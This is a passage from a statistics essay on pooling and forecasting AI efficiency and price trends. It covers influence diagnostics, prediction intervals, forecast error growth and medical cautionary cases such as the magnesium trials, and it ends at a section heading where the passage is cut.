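An outlier lies unusually far from what the other estimates predict, but it isn't necessarily influential. Scher's estimate and the least-squares result are both 20×, so they are equally far from the mean. Removing the least-squares result lowers the mean to 4.3×, while removing Scher's estimate lowers it only to 6.8×, because Scher's interval is so wide that the estimate has only 6% of the weight.

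A study can also be influential without being an outlier. The documentation of metafor, a meta-analysis package for the statistics program R, includes a regression on 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, with latitude and publication year as moderators. Two trials are far enough from the model's predictions to count as outliers by a common rule. The software flags a third trial as influential, though its result is unremarkable, and flags neither of the outliers. Removing the third trial shifts the estimated effects of latitude and year by more than two standard errors each, probably because there were few other trials with a similar combination of latitude and year.

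### Leaving out one estimate at a time

The table shows the random-effects results for the five training estimates with each one left out in turn. Every row has its own DerSimonian–Laird estimate of the between-study variance τ².

| Estimate left out | Pooled mean | 95% interval | τ² | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5× | 2.9× to 19× | 0.48 | 43% |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 9.0× | 3.2× to 25× | 0.47 | 44% |
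| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | 7.6× | 2.2× to 26× | 0.80 | 55% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least squares | 4.3× | 1.7× to 11× | 0 | 0% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 10× | 4.0× to 27× | 0.28 | 29% |
| Scher, 2025 | 6.8× | 2.3× to 20× | 0.65 | 56% |

Training efficiency improves severalfold a year in every row, so this conclusion doesn't depend on any single estimate, but the exact rate does. The compute needed for training would fall a hundredfold in 2.0 years at 10× a year and in 3.2 years at 4.3×.

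The measured heterogeneity depends even more on the least-squares result. Without it, τ² and I² are both zero, because the other four estimates are so imprecise that sampling error can explain their differences. Dropping the least-squares result also lowers the standard error of the mean from 0.48 to 0.47, even though that result is the most precise estimate.

Removing the 6× result hardly changes the mean but raises τ² from 0.48 to 0.80, because the remaining estimates are all at 3× or 20×. This can change a conclusion. In Tadepalli's model of AI systems that do AI research, one condition for accelerating progress is a log rate above 0.86, or about 2.4× a year. With all five estimates, the interval starts at 2.9× and excludes that value. Removing any one of the 6× result, the least-squares result or Scher's estimate makes the interval include it. Even with all five estimates, the conclusion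 depends on the choice of interval, because the modified Hartung–Knapp interval starts at 2.0×.

When one study supplies several results, the analyst should also remove them together. *Outlier detection and influence diagnostics in network meta-analysis* (2019) removes one whole trial at a time from a set of medical trials that compare several treatments. Removing both 2025 results by Ho and colleagues, which come from largely the same data, gives a mean of 3.6×, with an interval of 1.2× to 11×.

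### Measures of influence

Viechtbauer and Cheung adapted the standard influence measures from ordinary regression to meta-analysis in 2010. Let $\hat\mu$ be the pooled mean log rate, and let $\hat\mu_{(-i)}$ and $\hat\tau^2_{(-i)}$ be the mean and between-study variance without study $i$. The studentised deleted residual is

$$t_i=\frac{y_i-\hat\mu_{(-i)}}{\sqrt{v_i+\hat\tau^2_{(-i)}+\text{Var}(\hat\mu_{(-i)})}}.$$

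The studentized deleted residual compares a study with the mean of the others, because an influential study pulls the overall mean toward itself and so looks less unusual than it is. The least-squares log rate is 3.00 and the mean of the other four is 1.45. The gap of 1.55 has a standard error of 0.64, so the residual is 2.4.

DFFITS measures how far the mean moves, in standard errors, and Cook's distance is the square of that shift:

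$$\text{DFFITS}_i=\frac{\hat\mu-\hat\mu_{(-i)}}{\text{SE}(\hat\mu)},\qquad D_i=\frac{(\hat\mu-\hat\mu_{(-i)})^2}{\text{Var}(\hat\mu)}.$$

A related measure, DFBETAS, gives the shift in each regression coefficient. A simple pooled mean has only one coefficient, so DFBETAS and DFFITS are nearly the same. They differ in a meta-regression, where Cook's distance combines the changes in all the predictions.

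| Estimate | Deleted residual | DFFITS | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | −0.17 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least squares | 2.40 | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | −1.17 | −0.64 | 0.42 |
| Scher, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Some versions of DFFITS calculate the standard error using the τ² estimated after the deletion, which would raise the least-squares value from 1.2 to 1.8.

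For a pooled mean, metafor flags a study if its Cook's distance is above about 0.45 or its DFBETAS is above 1. The least-squares result exceeds both cut-offs, while the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, with a Cook's distance of 0.42, falls just below the first. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, according to the package's documentation, so such a small gap doesn't justify assuming that the estimate has little influence on the pooled mean.

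Cut-offs for residuals also vary. Viechtbauer and Cheung used 1.96 as an illustration, but some analysts use 3, and the least-squares residual of 2.4 is between the two. If the model is right, each residual has about a 5% chance of exceeding 1.96. With five estimates, the chance that at least one residual exceeds 1.96 is more than 20%, and the chance that at least one exceeds 2.4 is about 8%. These figures treat the residuals as independent and normally distributed, which is only roughly true with so few studies. A more careful method is to simulate many datasets from the fitted model and see how large the residuals get by chance.

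### Baujat and GOSH plots

A Baujat plot helps separate studies that only disagree with the others from those that also move the mean. According to metafor's *Baujat Plot* page, the horizontal axis shows each study's contribution to Cochran's Q. The vertical axis shows its influence on the common-effect mean, measured as the squared change in that mean when the analyst removes the study, scaled by the mean's variance.

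The least-squares result and the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues are close together on the horizontal axis, contributing 2.7 and 2.3 to Q. On the vertical axis, which shows influence, they are at 3.0 and 0.5, so the least-squares result has about six times as much influence. It also accounts for more of the disagreement than its contribution to Q suggests. Removing it lowers Q by 5.8, because the mean then moves toward the remaining estimates and fits them better.

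The example on metafor's page has 65 trials, and a plot is a quick way to find the few that most affect the result. With five studies, a table works just as well.

Olkin, Dahabreh and Trikalinos proposed the GOSH (graphical display of study heterogeneity) plot in 2012. The analyst calculates the common-effect mean for every possible subset of the studies and plots each mean against a measure of heterogeneity such as I². According to metafor's *GOSH Plot* page, the means form one roughly symmetrical peak if the studies are homogeneous. Several peaks suggest outliers or distinct subgroups. Coloring the subsets that include a particular study shows whether that study is responsible for the extra peaks. The page's example uses trials of magnesium after heart attacks, where the largest trial contradicted the smaller ones.

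Five estimates have 31 non-empty subsets. The 16 that include the least-squares result have means between 9.4× and 20×. Of the 15 that leave it out, 14 have means between 3.0× and 7.4×, and the other is Scher's estimate alone, at 20×. Any estimate with half of the weight and a value far from most of the others could produce a gap like the one between 7.4× and 9.4×, because the subsets reuse the same five numbers. The plot shows which estimate drives the mean, but five studies are too few to show whether the gap reflects real subgroups.

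Neither plot can reveal an error that all the studies share. An average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so every subset here has a mean from 3× to 20×. If a flaw in a common database doubled every estimate, the pooled mean would be twice what it should be, and removing studies would not reveal the flaw.

### Outliers that hide each other

Removing one estimate at a time can miss two similar outliers, because each makes the other look normal. Statisticians call this masking. Suppose another team reanalyzes the data behind the least-squares result and also gets 20×, with the same standard error. The random-effects mean of the six estimates is then 10×. Removing either copy returns the mean to the original 7.5×. Each copy's studentised residual is 1.0, compared with 2.4 without the duplicate, so neither looks unusual, but removing both lowers the mean to 4.3×.

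The opposite problem is swamping, in which an outlier makes an ordinary estimate look unusual. The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues has a residual of −1.2 with the least-squares result included and −0.6 without it. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) reports simulations of much larger regressions in which a leave-one-out method missed many influential points and, in some cases, wrongly flagged nearly all the ordinary ones.

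Masking is a particular risk for AI trends because researchers often reuse the same data. With few studies, an analyst can leave out each pair of estimates in turn, as well as each single estimate. Five estimates form only ten pairs, and leaving out each pair in turn gives common-effect means from 3.6× to 15×.

### When the interval has the influence

A study's standard error can affect the result as much as its estimate can. For example, the preprint of the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues has a much narrower interval than the later version.

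Using the preprint's narrower interval lowers the common-effect mean from 9.6× to about 5×. Removing the study would raise the mean to 11× with either interval.

The random-effects mean is less sensitive, falling from 7.5× to 6.4×. Its weights are $1/(v_i+\tau^2)$, so even a perfectly precise study can't have a weight above $1/\tau^2$. This limit is an advantage when the published standard errors are unreliable.

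Leave-one-out calculations take each interval as given, so an analyst has to test the intervals separately, for example by halving and doubling each standard error in turn to see how far the mean moves.

### One model in a price series

A single data point can also have a large influence on the estimate within a study. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 fell 700-fold per year, but this estimate comes from only four models, released between May and December 2024. The next table shows the rate with each model left out in turn.

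| Model left out | Price per million tokens | Log rate | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.6 | 700× |
| GPT-4o, May | $7.50 | 1.9 | 6.4× |
| GPT-4o mini, July | $0.26 | 7.5 | 1,800× |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, September | $0.13 | 6.2 | 490× |
| Phi 4, December | $0.12 | 11.0 | 61,000× |

The highest rate is more than 9,000 times the lowest. The models at the two ends matter most because points far from the middle have the most leverage on the slope. Prices also don't follow a straight line, even on a log scale. They fell 29-fold in the first 66 days, by half in the next 68 and by only 8% in the last 80. Leaving out GPT-4o removes the initial collapse from the fit, while leaving out Phi 4 removes most of the period in which prices had nearly stopped falling.

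The same model can steepen one trend and flatten another. Phi 4 flattens this series, but it raises the rate from about 30× to nearly 900× in the series for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. Dropping Phi 4 from the whole study would therefore not correct a consistent bias.

The four prices in the MATH-500 series are record lows, each below the last by construction, so the decline is certain. But the data can't support a precise annual rate. An ordinary 95% interval for the log rate runs from about −6 to 19, which includes zero, so this test can't establish a decline from the four prices alone. It is safer to say that the lowest price fell about 62-fold in seven months, mostly in the first two.

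The 6.4× figure, which excludes GPT-4o, measures how fast prices fell after a much cheaper model had already appeared. It doesn't correct the 700× figure, because GPT-4o's price is accurate and its score defines the milestone.

Groups of older prices can be influential too. When Epoch AI removed all prices from before January 2024, the median decline across its series rose from 50× to 200× a year. Epoch AI interpreted this as an acceleration in price declines. That interpretation is reasonable, but if it is right, the 50× median describes neither period well.

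Each model matters less in a larger dataset, but one paper can still contribute many similar models. In their 2024 study of training efficiency, Ho and colleagues used at most three models from any paper, which excluded about 50 others. They did this because related models can make a trend look more certain than it is, and the rule also limits each paper's influence.

### What to do with an influential estimate

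An analyst should first check the source of each influential estimate. *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2026) reports that highly influential estimates often turn out to be transcription errors or measurements of something slightly different, while others reflect an important moderator. The analyst should correct documented errors and keep the corrected estimates, and should model a moderator instead of deleting the study that revealed it.

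Errors vary in how much they affect an estimate. Epoch AI notes that Whitfill found a bug in the 2024 study's code that barely affected the numbers. But when Scher corrected a few compute figures, an early estimate fell from about 200× a year to nearly 60×.

Havranek and colleagues also measured how often the treatment of unusual estimates changes a conclusion. They took 358 meta-analyses from psychology, psychotherapy and exercise research, each with at least ten estimates, and tried four treatments on each:

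- removing the largest effect
- removing estimates with studentised residuals beyond 3
- removing estimates with large DFBETAS
- winsorising, which pulls the most extreme 5% of values at each end in to the 5th and 95th percentiles

The pooled effects barely changed. But in 11.5% of the meta-analyses, at least one treatment changed whether the effect was statistically significant, almost always when the original result was close to the threshold. These changes were more common when the researchers included meta-analyses with as few as five estimates. AI trends are a different kind of data, so these rates may not apply to them, but small collections of AI estimates are likely to be at least as fragile.

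The researchers disagree about which treatment of extreme values is best. Winsorising changed the fewest conclusions, but every change in significance it caused was from nonsignificant to significant. It also alters values regardless of why they are extreme.

If no error or moderator explains an influential estimate, Havranek and colleagues would omit it and report the results with and without it. They also want analysts to decide in advance which result will be the main one. Viechtbauer and Cheung are more cautious about deletion and recommend using the diagnostics as part of a sensitivity analysis. Their caution suits the AI estimates better, because there are few studies and nobody knows which are closest to the truth. Deleting an estimate that disagrees with the others will usually make the rest look more consistent, even if the deleted one was right.

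A good reason to exclude an estimate applies whatever its value. The least-squares regression can hardly separate better software from growing compute, which would be just as true if its result had been 3×. An analyst who decided beforehand to keep only each team's preferred result could therefore use 4.3× as the main figure. Without such a rule, the analyst should report 7.5× with the least-squares result and 4.3× without it, and explain why they differ.

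## From a pooled rate to a forecast

The random-effects mean of the five training estimates is 7.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9× to 19×. A prediction interval also accounts for how far a single true rate may lie from that mean.

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares two sets of studies that give identical confidence intervals for the mean effect. The first contains eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, with no measurable heterogeneity. The second contains 80 invented studies with widely scattered results. Both sets have the same mean, and they have the same standard error because the larger number of studies in the second set offsets their greater scatter. However, the effect in one more study would be much harder to predict from the second set.

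### Deriving the prediction interval

In the random-effects model, the true rate in a new comparable study, $\theta_{\text{new}}$, comes from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The analyst has only an estimate of the mean, $\hat\mu$, which has its own standard error. The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}-\hat\mu \sim N\!\left(0,\ \tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2\right).$$

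If the analyst knew $\tau^2$, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 times the square root of this variance to either side of the mean. Because $\tau^2$ is also an estimate, Higgins and colleagues replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of studies:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

They describe $k-2$ as a compromise that works with as few as three studies. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc modification.

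For the five training estimates, $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.475 and the squared standard error is 0.233. Their sum is 0.708, and its square root is 0.84. With three degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval is 2.02 ± 2.68 on the log scale, or 0.5× to 109× a year.

If researchers added an unlimited number of studies and the estimates of the mean and τ stayed the same, the confidence interval would shrink to a single point, 7.5×. The prediction interval would still run from 1.9× to 29×, because the true rates would differ between studies.

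The formula predicts a true rate. A published figure also contains sampling error, so its range is wider. If the new study had a standard error of 0.8, which is typical of these five, the 95% range for its published figure would be about 0.2× to 300× a year, so a new estimate of 200× a year would not contradict the earlier ones.

### Why the interval includes no progress

A factor below 1× would mean that developers needed more compute each year to reach the same capability. None of the five studies found this, and their published intervals all start at 1.5× or higher. The lower limit of 0.5× comes from the formula.

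The prediction interval includes zero progress partly because the multiplier is large. With 1.96 in place of 3.18, the interval would run from 1.4× to 39× and exclude zero progress. The formula also places both limits at the same distance from the mean on the log scale, so widening the interval to allow for very fast progress widens it equally toward slow or negative progress. Most of the published intervals are much longer on the upper side.

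The formula gives a probability of about 5% that a new true rate is below 1×. The 90% prediction interval runs from 1.04× to 54×, and the 80% interval from 1.9× to 30×. The 80% interval is more useful for most planning because the ends of the 95% interval depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tails.

In medicine, prediction intervals often extend to no effect. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout et al., 2016) examined 479 Cochrane meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect and some measured heterogeneity. In 72% of them, the prediction interval extended to no effect or to an effect in the opposite direction.

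The interval also reflects any bias that differs between studies. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, therefore consider the interval most appropriate when the studies have a low risk of bias. The training estimates don't meet that condition. Their range, from 0.5× to 109×, comes partly from their different methods.

### When the estimated variance is zero

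An estimate of zero for τ² can make the prediction interval much too narrow. For example, replacing the published values with interval midpoints gives an estimate of zero and a prediction interval from 4.7× to 36×. The upper limit is then about 8 times the lower limit, compared with about 210 times for the published values, even though the replacement adds no information about how much the true rates differ.

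Averaging Ho and colleagues' two 2025 results, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, removes double counting and also gives an estimate of zero. The prediction interval becomes 1.0× to 36×, which is narrower than before even though it uses fewer estimates.

IntHout and colleagues suggest checking a forecast by assuming a little heterogeneity even when the estimate is zero. They set I² to 20% in 441 significant meta-analyses whose estimated I² was zero, and about three-quarters of the prediction intervals included the value for no effect. For the midpoints of the AI estimates, an I² of 20% means a τ² of 0.16, which widens the prediction interval from 4.7×–36× to 2.1×–74×.

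### How often the intervals are right

Statisticians test prediction intervals by simulation. They choose a true mean and τ², generate artificial studies, calculate the interval and check whether it contains a newly drawn true effect. They repeat this many times, and the proportion of intervals that contain the new effect is the coverage, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

In *Random effects meta-analysis*, Partlett and Riley (2016) ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of conditions. With five equally large studies, the standard formula had 94.9% coverage when τ² was ten times the typical sampling variance and 92.8% when the two were equal. When they were equal but one study was ten times as large as the others, coverage fell to 87.2%. The AI example most resembles this last case, because τ² is about three-quarters of the typical sampling variance and the least-squares result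 is much more precise than the rest. The interval from 0.5× to 109× may therefore warrant somewhat less than 95% confidence, despite its width.

Coverage can be slow to approach 95% as studies are added. With equal-sized studies and τ² equal to the sampling variance, coverage was 100% with three studies, fell to 88.3% with ten, and returned to about 95% only with a hundred. It was 100% with three because the multiplier for one degree of freedom is 12.7, which makes the intervals very wide.

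These percentages are averages over many meta-analyses, and a single interval can cover much more or less. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of true effects each simulated interval contained. With five studies and high heterogeneity, 60% of the intervals from one of the best methods contained more than 99% of the true effects. A few contained only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to about 95%. An analyst with one set of five studies can't tell which kind of interval they have.

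### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

That method is the parametric bootstrap of Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*. It uses many plausible values of τ² instead of one. It draws them from a confidence distribution, which combines the confidence intervals for τ² at every level from 1% to 99%. For each value, it recalculates the mean, then adds a random error for the uncertainty in that mean and a random difference between studies. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the prediction interval. Mátrai and colleagues found that its average coverage stayed close to 95% even with three to five studies.

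In *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, Noma and Schwarzer (2026) changed how the bootstrap represents uncertainty in the mean. Their intervals are slightly wider and had equal or higher coverage in most of their simulations. One example combines six comparisons of blood-thinning drugs with placebo or another control for preventing strokes, with τ² estimated at zero. The standard formula predicts that the drugs will multiply the odds of a stroke by between 0.24 and 0.59 in a new study. The new method gives 0.20 to 0.77, which allows for a much smaller benefit.

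In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) also average over a confidence distribution for τ². Their method of combining studies allows the interval to be asymmetric when the estimates are, which would suit AI estimates with long upper tails. They recommend showing the whole predictive distribution because an interval discards most of its information.

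With the half-normal prior of scale 1 used earlier, a Bayesian analysis of the five training estimates gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.9× to 59× and a probability of about 3% that the rate is below 1×. Halving the prior's scale narrows the interval to 1.7× to 32×. The choice of prior affects this interval much more than it affected the mean. Noma and Schwarzer warn that Bayesian prediction intervals may have poor coverage in small meta-analyses, depending on the prior.

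| Method for the five training estimates | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| Standard formula, multiplier 1.96 | 1.4× to 39× |
| Standard formula, $t$ with 4 degrees of freedom | 0.7× to 78× |
| Standard formula, $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.5× to 109× |
| Kronthaler and Held's distribution for τ², ordinary weighted mean | roughly 0.6× to 80× |
| Bayesian, prior scale 1 | 0.9× to 59× |
| Bayesian, prior scale 0.5 | 1.7× to 32× |
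| Interval midpoints, $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom | 4.7× to 36× |

Software packages differ in their defaults, and Mátrai and colleagues note that metafor uses the 1.96 multiplier unless the analyst changes it. Two analysts with the same data and model could therefore disagree about whether the interval includes zero progress, so a report should name the method.

### A new study is not a future year

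All these intervals apply to the true rate in another study like the five pooled, one that looks back at released models over a similar period and with a similar method. A forecast, however, concerns years that none of the studies cover.

A meta-analysis's prediction interval can be narrow even when future progress is very uncertain. Suppose five perfect studies all found that training became 7.5 times as efficient in 2025. The prediction interval would shrink to a single point, and a sixth perfect study of 2025 would also find 7.5×. But progress in 2027 could still be 2× or 30×.

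IntHout and colleagues stress that the interval is valid only for settings similar to those in the meta-analysis. Forecasters often have reason to think the future will differ, for instance because they expect growth in compute to slow.

The rate of decline can change, as it recently did in Zhu's quality-adjusted price index. The index fell at an average log rate of 0.51 a year over the whole period to July 2026, but from January to July 2026 its monthly changes added up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. At the average rate, it would have fallen by 0.30 over those seven months, which is outside the interval.

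A forecaster working at the end of 2025 would have done worse. The annual rate and the later rise imply that the index fell by about 0.8 during 2025. Extending that trend for seven months would have predicted a further fall of about 40%, but the index rose by about 5%. The index falls mainly when important new models such as DeepSeek-R1 arrive, so its change over half a year depends largely on whether companies release one.

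### How errors grow with the horizon

A forecast therefore needs a model of change over time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed one from the costs of 53 technologies. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the cost in year $t$. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t.$$

In this equation, $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. An ordinary trend line treats each shock as temporary, so the cost returns to the line the next year. In the random walk, each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so the shocks accumulate. After $h$ years their total has a variance of $hK^2$, which remains in the forecast error even if the forecaster knows $\mu$ exactly.

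In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the drift from past data. With $m$ past yearly changes, the estimate has a variance of $K^2/m$, and a forecast over $h$ years multiplies the error by $h$. The total variance is

$$K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

Many of Farmer and Lafond's series had 15 or 20 yearly costs. With 15 past changes and a three-year forecast, the bracket is 3.6, so most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. Many AI series cover only about three years. For the same forecast, the bracket is then 6, and uncertainty about the drift contributes as much variance as future shocks.

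Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting costs from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing the forecasts with actual costs. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility, the errors followed the same general distribution across technologies and horizons. They also found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, so they extended the model to allow for this.

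Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and a simple extrapolation from 2013 would have made a further fall by 2030 look certain. Farmer and Lafond used their model to estimate a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Averaging forecasts from several methods may not reduce the error much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts that link cost to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right, as is agreement between studies that share a database.

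AI may change faster, or in larger steps, than most of the 53 technologies, and nobody has published a comparable test on a large set of AI trends. Farmer and Lafond's model is still a better starting point than a straight line with no shocks, because its predicted errors grow with the forecast horizon, as real forecast errors do.

### Compounding over three years

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and its cost falls only because training becomes more efficient. The table extends each rate for three years, assuming no shocks and no change in the rate.

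| Annual rate | Gain after three years | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean, 7.5× | 420× | $240,000 |
| Lower confidence limit, 2.9× | 25× | $4 million |
| Upper confidence limit, 19× | 7,200× | $14,000 |
| Lower 80% prediction limit, 1.9× | 7× | $15 million |
| Upper 80% prediction limit, 30× | 26,000× | $4,000 |

The confidence limits differ about sevenfold after one year and almost 300-fold after three. Extending the 95% prediction limits gives an even wider range, from a sevenfold rise in cost to a 1.3-million-fold fall. Few people would believe either extreme, and a range that wide is a reason to look for better evidence about the particular case before relying on the pooled rate.

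A forecast based only on the mean rate can also be too low for budgeting. If the annual log rate is normally distributed with a mean of 2.02 and a standard deviation of 0.84, and one rate applies for all three years, the median cost of the run is $240,000, but the average is $5.7 million, about 24 times as high. The average is higher because a slow decline can leave the cost millions of dollars above the median, while a fast decline can bring it at most $240,000 below. A company setting aside money for many such projects needs the average, and would badly underestimate its costs by using the mean rate.

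A company with a deadline needs to know the probability that costs will fall far enough in time. If a project becomes affordable once costs fall 100-fold, the pooled mean implies that this will happen well within three years, but the predictive distribution gives only about a 70% probability that it will happen by then.

Yearly shocks also add uncertainty. If they had a standard deviation of 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, they alone would give the three-year log gain a standard deviation of 0.87. Uncertainty about the rate alone gives 2.5, and the two combined give 2.7. Uncertainty from the rate grows in proportion to the horizon, while uncertainty from accumulated shocks grows with its square root, so the rate accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty in longer forecasts.

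A simulation can carry these uncertainties into the forecast. Each run draws a value of τ², then a mean, then a rate for the specific case, then a shock for each year. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of future costs, from which the analyst can calculate an average or the probability of meeting a deadline. The analyst can also let the rate slow over time, or remove the part of τ that comes from known flaws in a method. These adjustments are judgments, and a good report states them separately from the pooled result.

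### What to report

Readers can check and reuse a pooled AI trend only if the report includes more than the mean. The table lists the minimum to report, with values from the five-estimate example.

| Item | Five-estimate example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Yearly gain in the compute efficiency of training at constant capability, mostly pre-training |
| Inputs | Five log rates and standard errors, with sources, periods, conversions and shared data |
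| Mean | 7.5× a year; 95% confidence interval 2.9× to 19×, or 2.0× to 29× with the modified Hartung–Knapp correction |
| Spread of true rates | τ = 0.69, a factor of two; 95% interval for τ from 0 to 2.5 |
| Prediction interval | 0.5× to 109× at 95%, 1.9× to 30× at 80%; standard formula with 3 degrees of freedom |
| Influence | Mean between 4.3× and 10× when one estimate is left out; 13× with interval midpoints |
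| Forecast and later check | A dated distribution for a named benchmark and score, with the data source that will settle it |

The last item is the easiest to omit, but without it nobody can tell whether the method works. Before the outcome is known, the analyst should fix the benchmark, the target score, the date and the rule for counting compute or cost. Otherwise the analyst can make almost any prediction look correct by choosing a favorable benchmark afterwards.

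One outcome can't show whether a 95% interval is reliable, since even a poor interval will often contain it. The analyst needs many forecasts, and can get some immediately by following Farmer and Lafond, who hid the data after a past date, forecast the hidden period and compared the forecasts with the hidden data.

A score for the whole distribution uses more of the information than counting hits and misses. Kronthaler and Held use the continuous ranked probability score,

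$$E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are independent random draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first term penalizes forecasts that are far from the outcome, and the second reduces the penalty for a forecast that admitted more uncertainty. For a single-number forecast, the score is simply the size of the error.

If the compute needed for a training run fell 50-fold in three years, the single forecast of 420× would score 2.1 on the log scale, and the bell curve described above would score 1.3. If it fell exactly 420-fold, the single forecast would score 0 and the bell curve 0.6. The average score over many forecasts would show whether the wide distribution was justified or the analyst could safely have been more precise.

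## How naive pooling has misled forecasts

Naive pooling means averaging published figures without checking their scale, precision, estimand, overlap or heterogeneity. The clearest evidence of how it misleads comes from medicine, where researchers sometimes run a large trial that can check the pooled result of earlier small ones. Forecasts of elections and solar costs show that averaging does not remove errors the estimates share. There is much less evidence for AI, and the best-known failure in AI forecasting did not involve pooling.

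### Magnesium after heart attacks

*A Note on Cherry-Picking in Meta-Analyses* recounts how Teo and colleagues pooled seven trials of intravenous magnesium for heart attack patients, using a common-effect model, and found significantly fewer deaths. LIMIT-2, a larger trial with 2,316 patients, also found a benefit. But ISIS-4, a later trial with about 58,000 patients, found no benefit.

*The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Shrier, Boivin et al., 2008) reconstructed the evidence at several stages. The table gives the odds of death with magnesium divided by the odds without it, so values below 1 favor magnesium.

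| Trials pooled | Patients | Common-effect odds ratio | Random-effects odds ratio | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 597 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.61) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.66) | 0% |
| First 10 | 3,685 | 0.64 (0.52 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.81) | 21% |
| First 20, including ISIS-4 | 63,047 | 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08) | 0.65 (0.48 to 0.87) | 59% |
| All 23 | 69,505 | 1.01 (0.96 to 1.07) | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92) | 59% |

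After ten trials, both models estimated that magnesium cut the odds of death by about a third, so choosing the other model would not have helped. The low I² of 21% was little warning either, but a prediction interval would have been a clearer one. Even with the smallest between-study variance compatible with that I², the standard formula gives a range of odds ratios from about 0.4 to just above 1, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

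ISIS-4 then supplied 92% of the patients in the 20-trial analysis, and the common-effect estimate moved to 1.02. The random-effects estimate barely changed, because the random-effects model limits the weight of any single study. An analyst who switched to that model because I² had risen would still have reported a significant benefit.

Shrier and colleagues showed these results to eight researchers who had published reviews or meta-analyses. After ten trials, five agreed that magnesium had proved beneficial, two were unsure and one disagreed. One of the skeptics thought the effect was too large to be credible and suspected publication bias. After ISIS-4, five still agreed and three disagreed.

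The trials may also have tested different treatments. *Lack of cardioprotection by single-dose magnesium prophylaxis on isoprenaline-induced myocardial infarction*, a study in rats, notes that patients in LIMIT-2 received magnesium before clot-dissolving drugs, while those in ISIS-4 received it afterwards. *The role of magnesium in cardiac arrest* lists differences in dose and duration as further possible explanations. But the later MAGIC trial included high-risk patients who could not have treatment to reopen the blocked artery, and found no improvement in survival. The most likely problem is therefore bias in the small trials. Pooling those trials produced an estimate that kept their bias but had a narrow interval.

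### How often large trials contradict meta-analyses

LeLorier and colleagues (1997) looked more systematically for cases like magnesium in *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*. They compared 12 trials with at least 1,000 patients each, from four leading journals, with 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same topics. The meta-analyses failed to predict the trial's result for 35% of the 40 outcomes. An editorial on the study, *The Promise and Problems of Meta-Analysis*, described the agreement as somewhat better than chance.

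The disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because LeLorier and colleagues compared conclusions about statistical significance. In every disagreement, one method found a significant effect and the other did not. The estimated effect sizes differed significantly in only 5 of the 40 comparisons.

Suppose a treatment works, and a meta-analysis and a later trial each have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The chance that exactly one detects it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. So two sound studies of the same true effect could disagree about as often as LeLorier and colleagues found.

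Large trials are also an imperfect standard. *Discrepancies among megatrials* examined 289 pairs of very large trials that tested the same treatment on the same kind of patient and measured the same outcome. The two results differed significantly in 27% of the pairs. The percentage was the same in a second set of 133 comparisons, taken from LeLorier and colleagues' article.

The choice of model mattered more in another comparison. *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* found 15 disagreements between large and smaller trials using random-effects calculations, and about twice as many using fixed-effects ones, which ignore differences between studies. Ten of the 15 had a plausible explanation, usually a difference in patients' underlying risk or in how researchers ran the trials. Only one pointed to publication bias. These comparisons support using wider intervals and looking for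 moderators, but they don't show that meta-analysis usually fails.

### Polls that erred together

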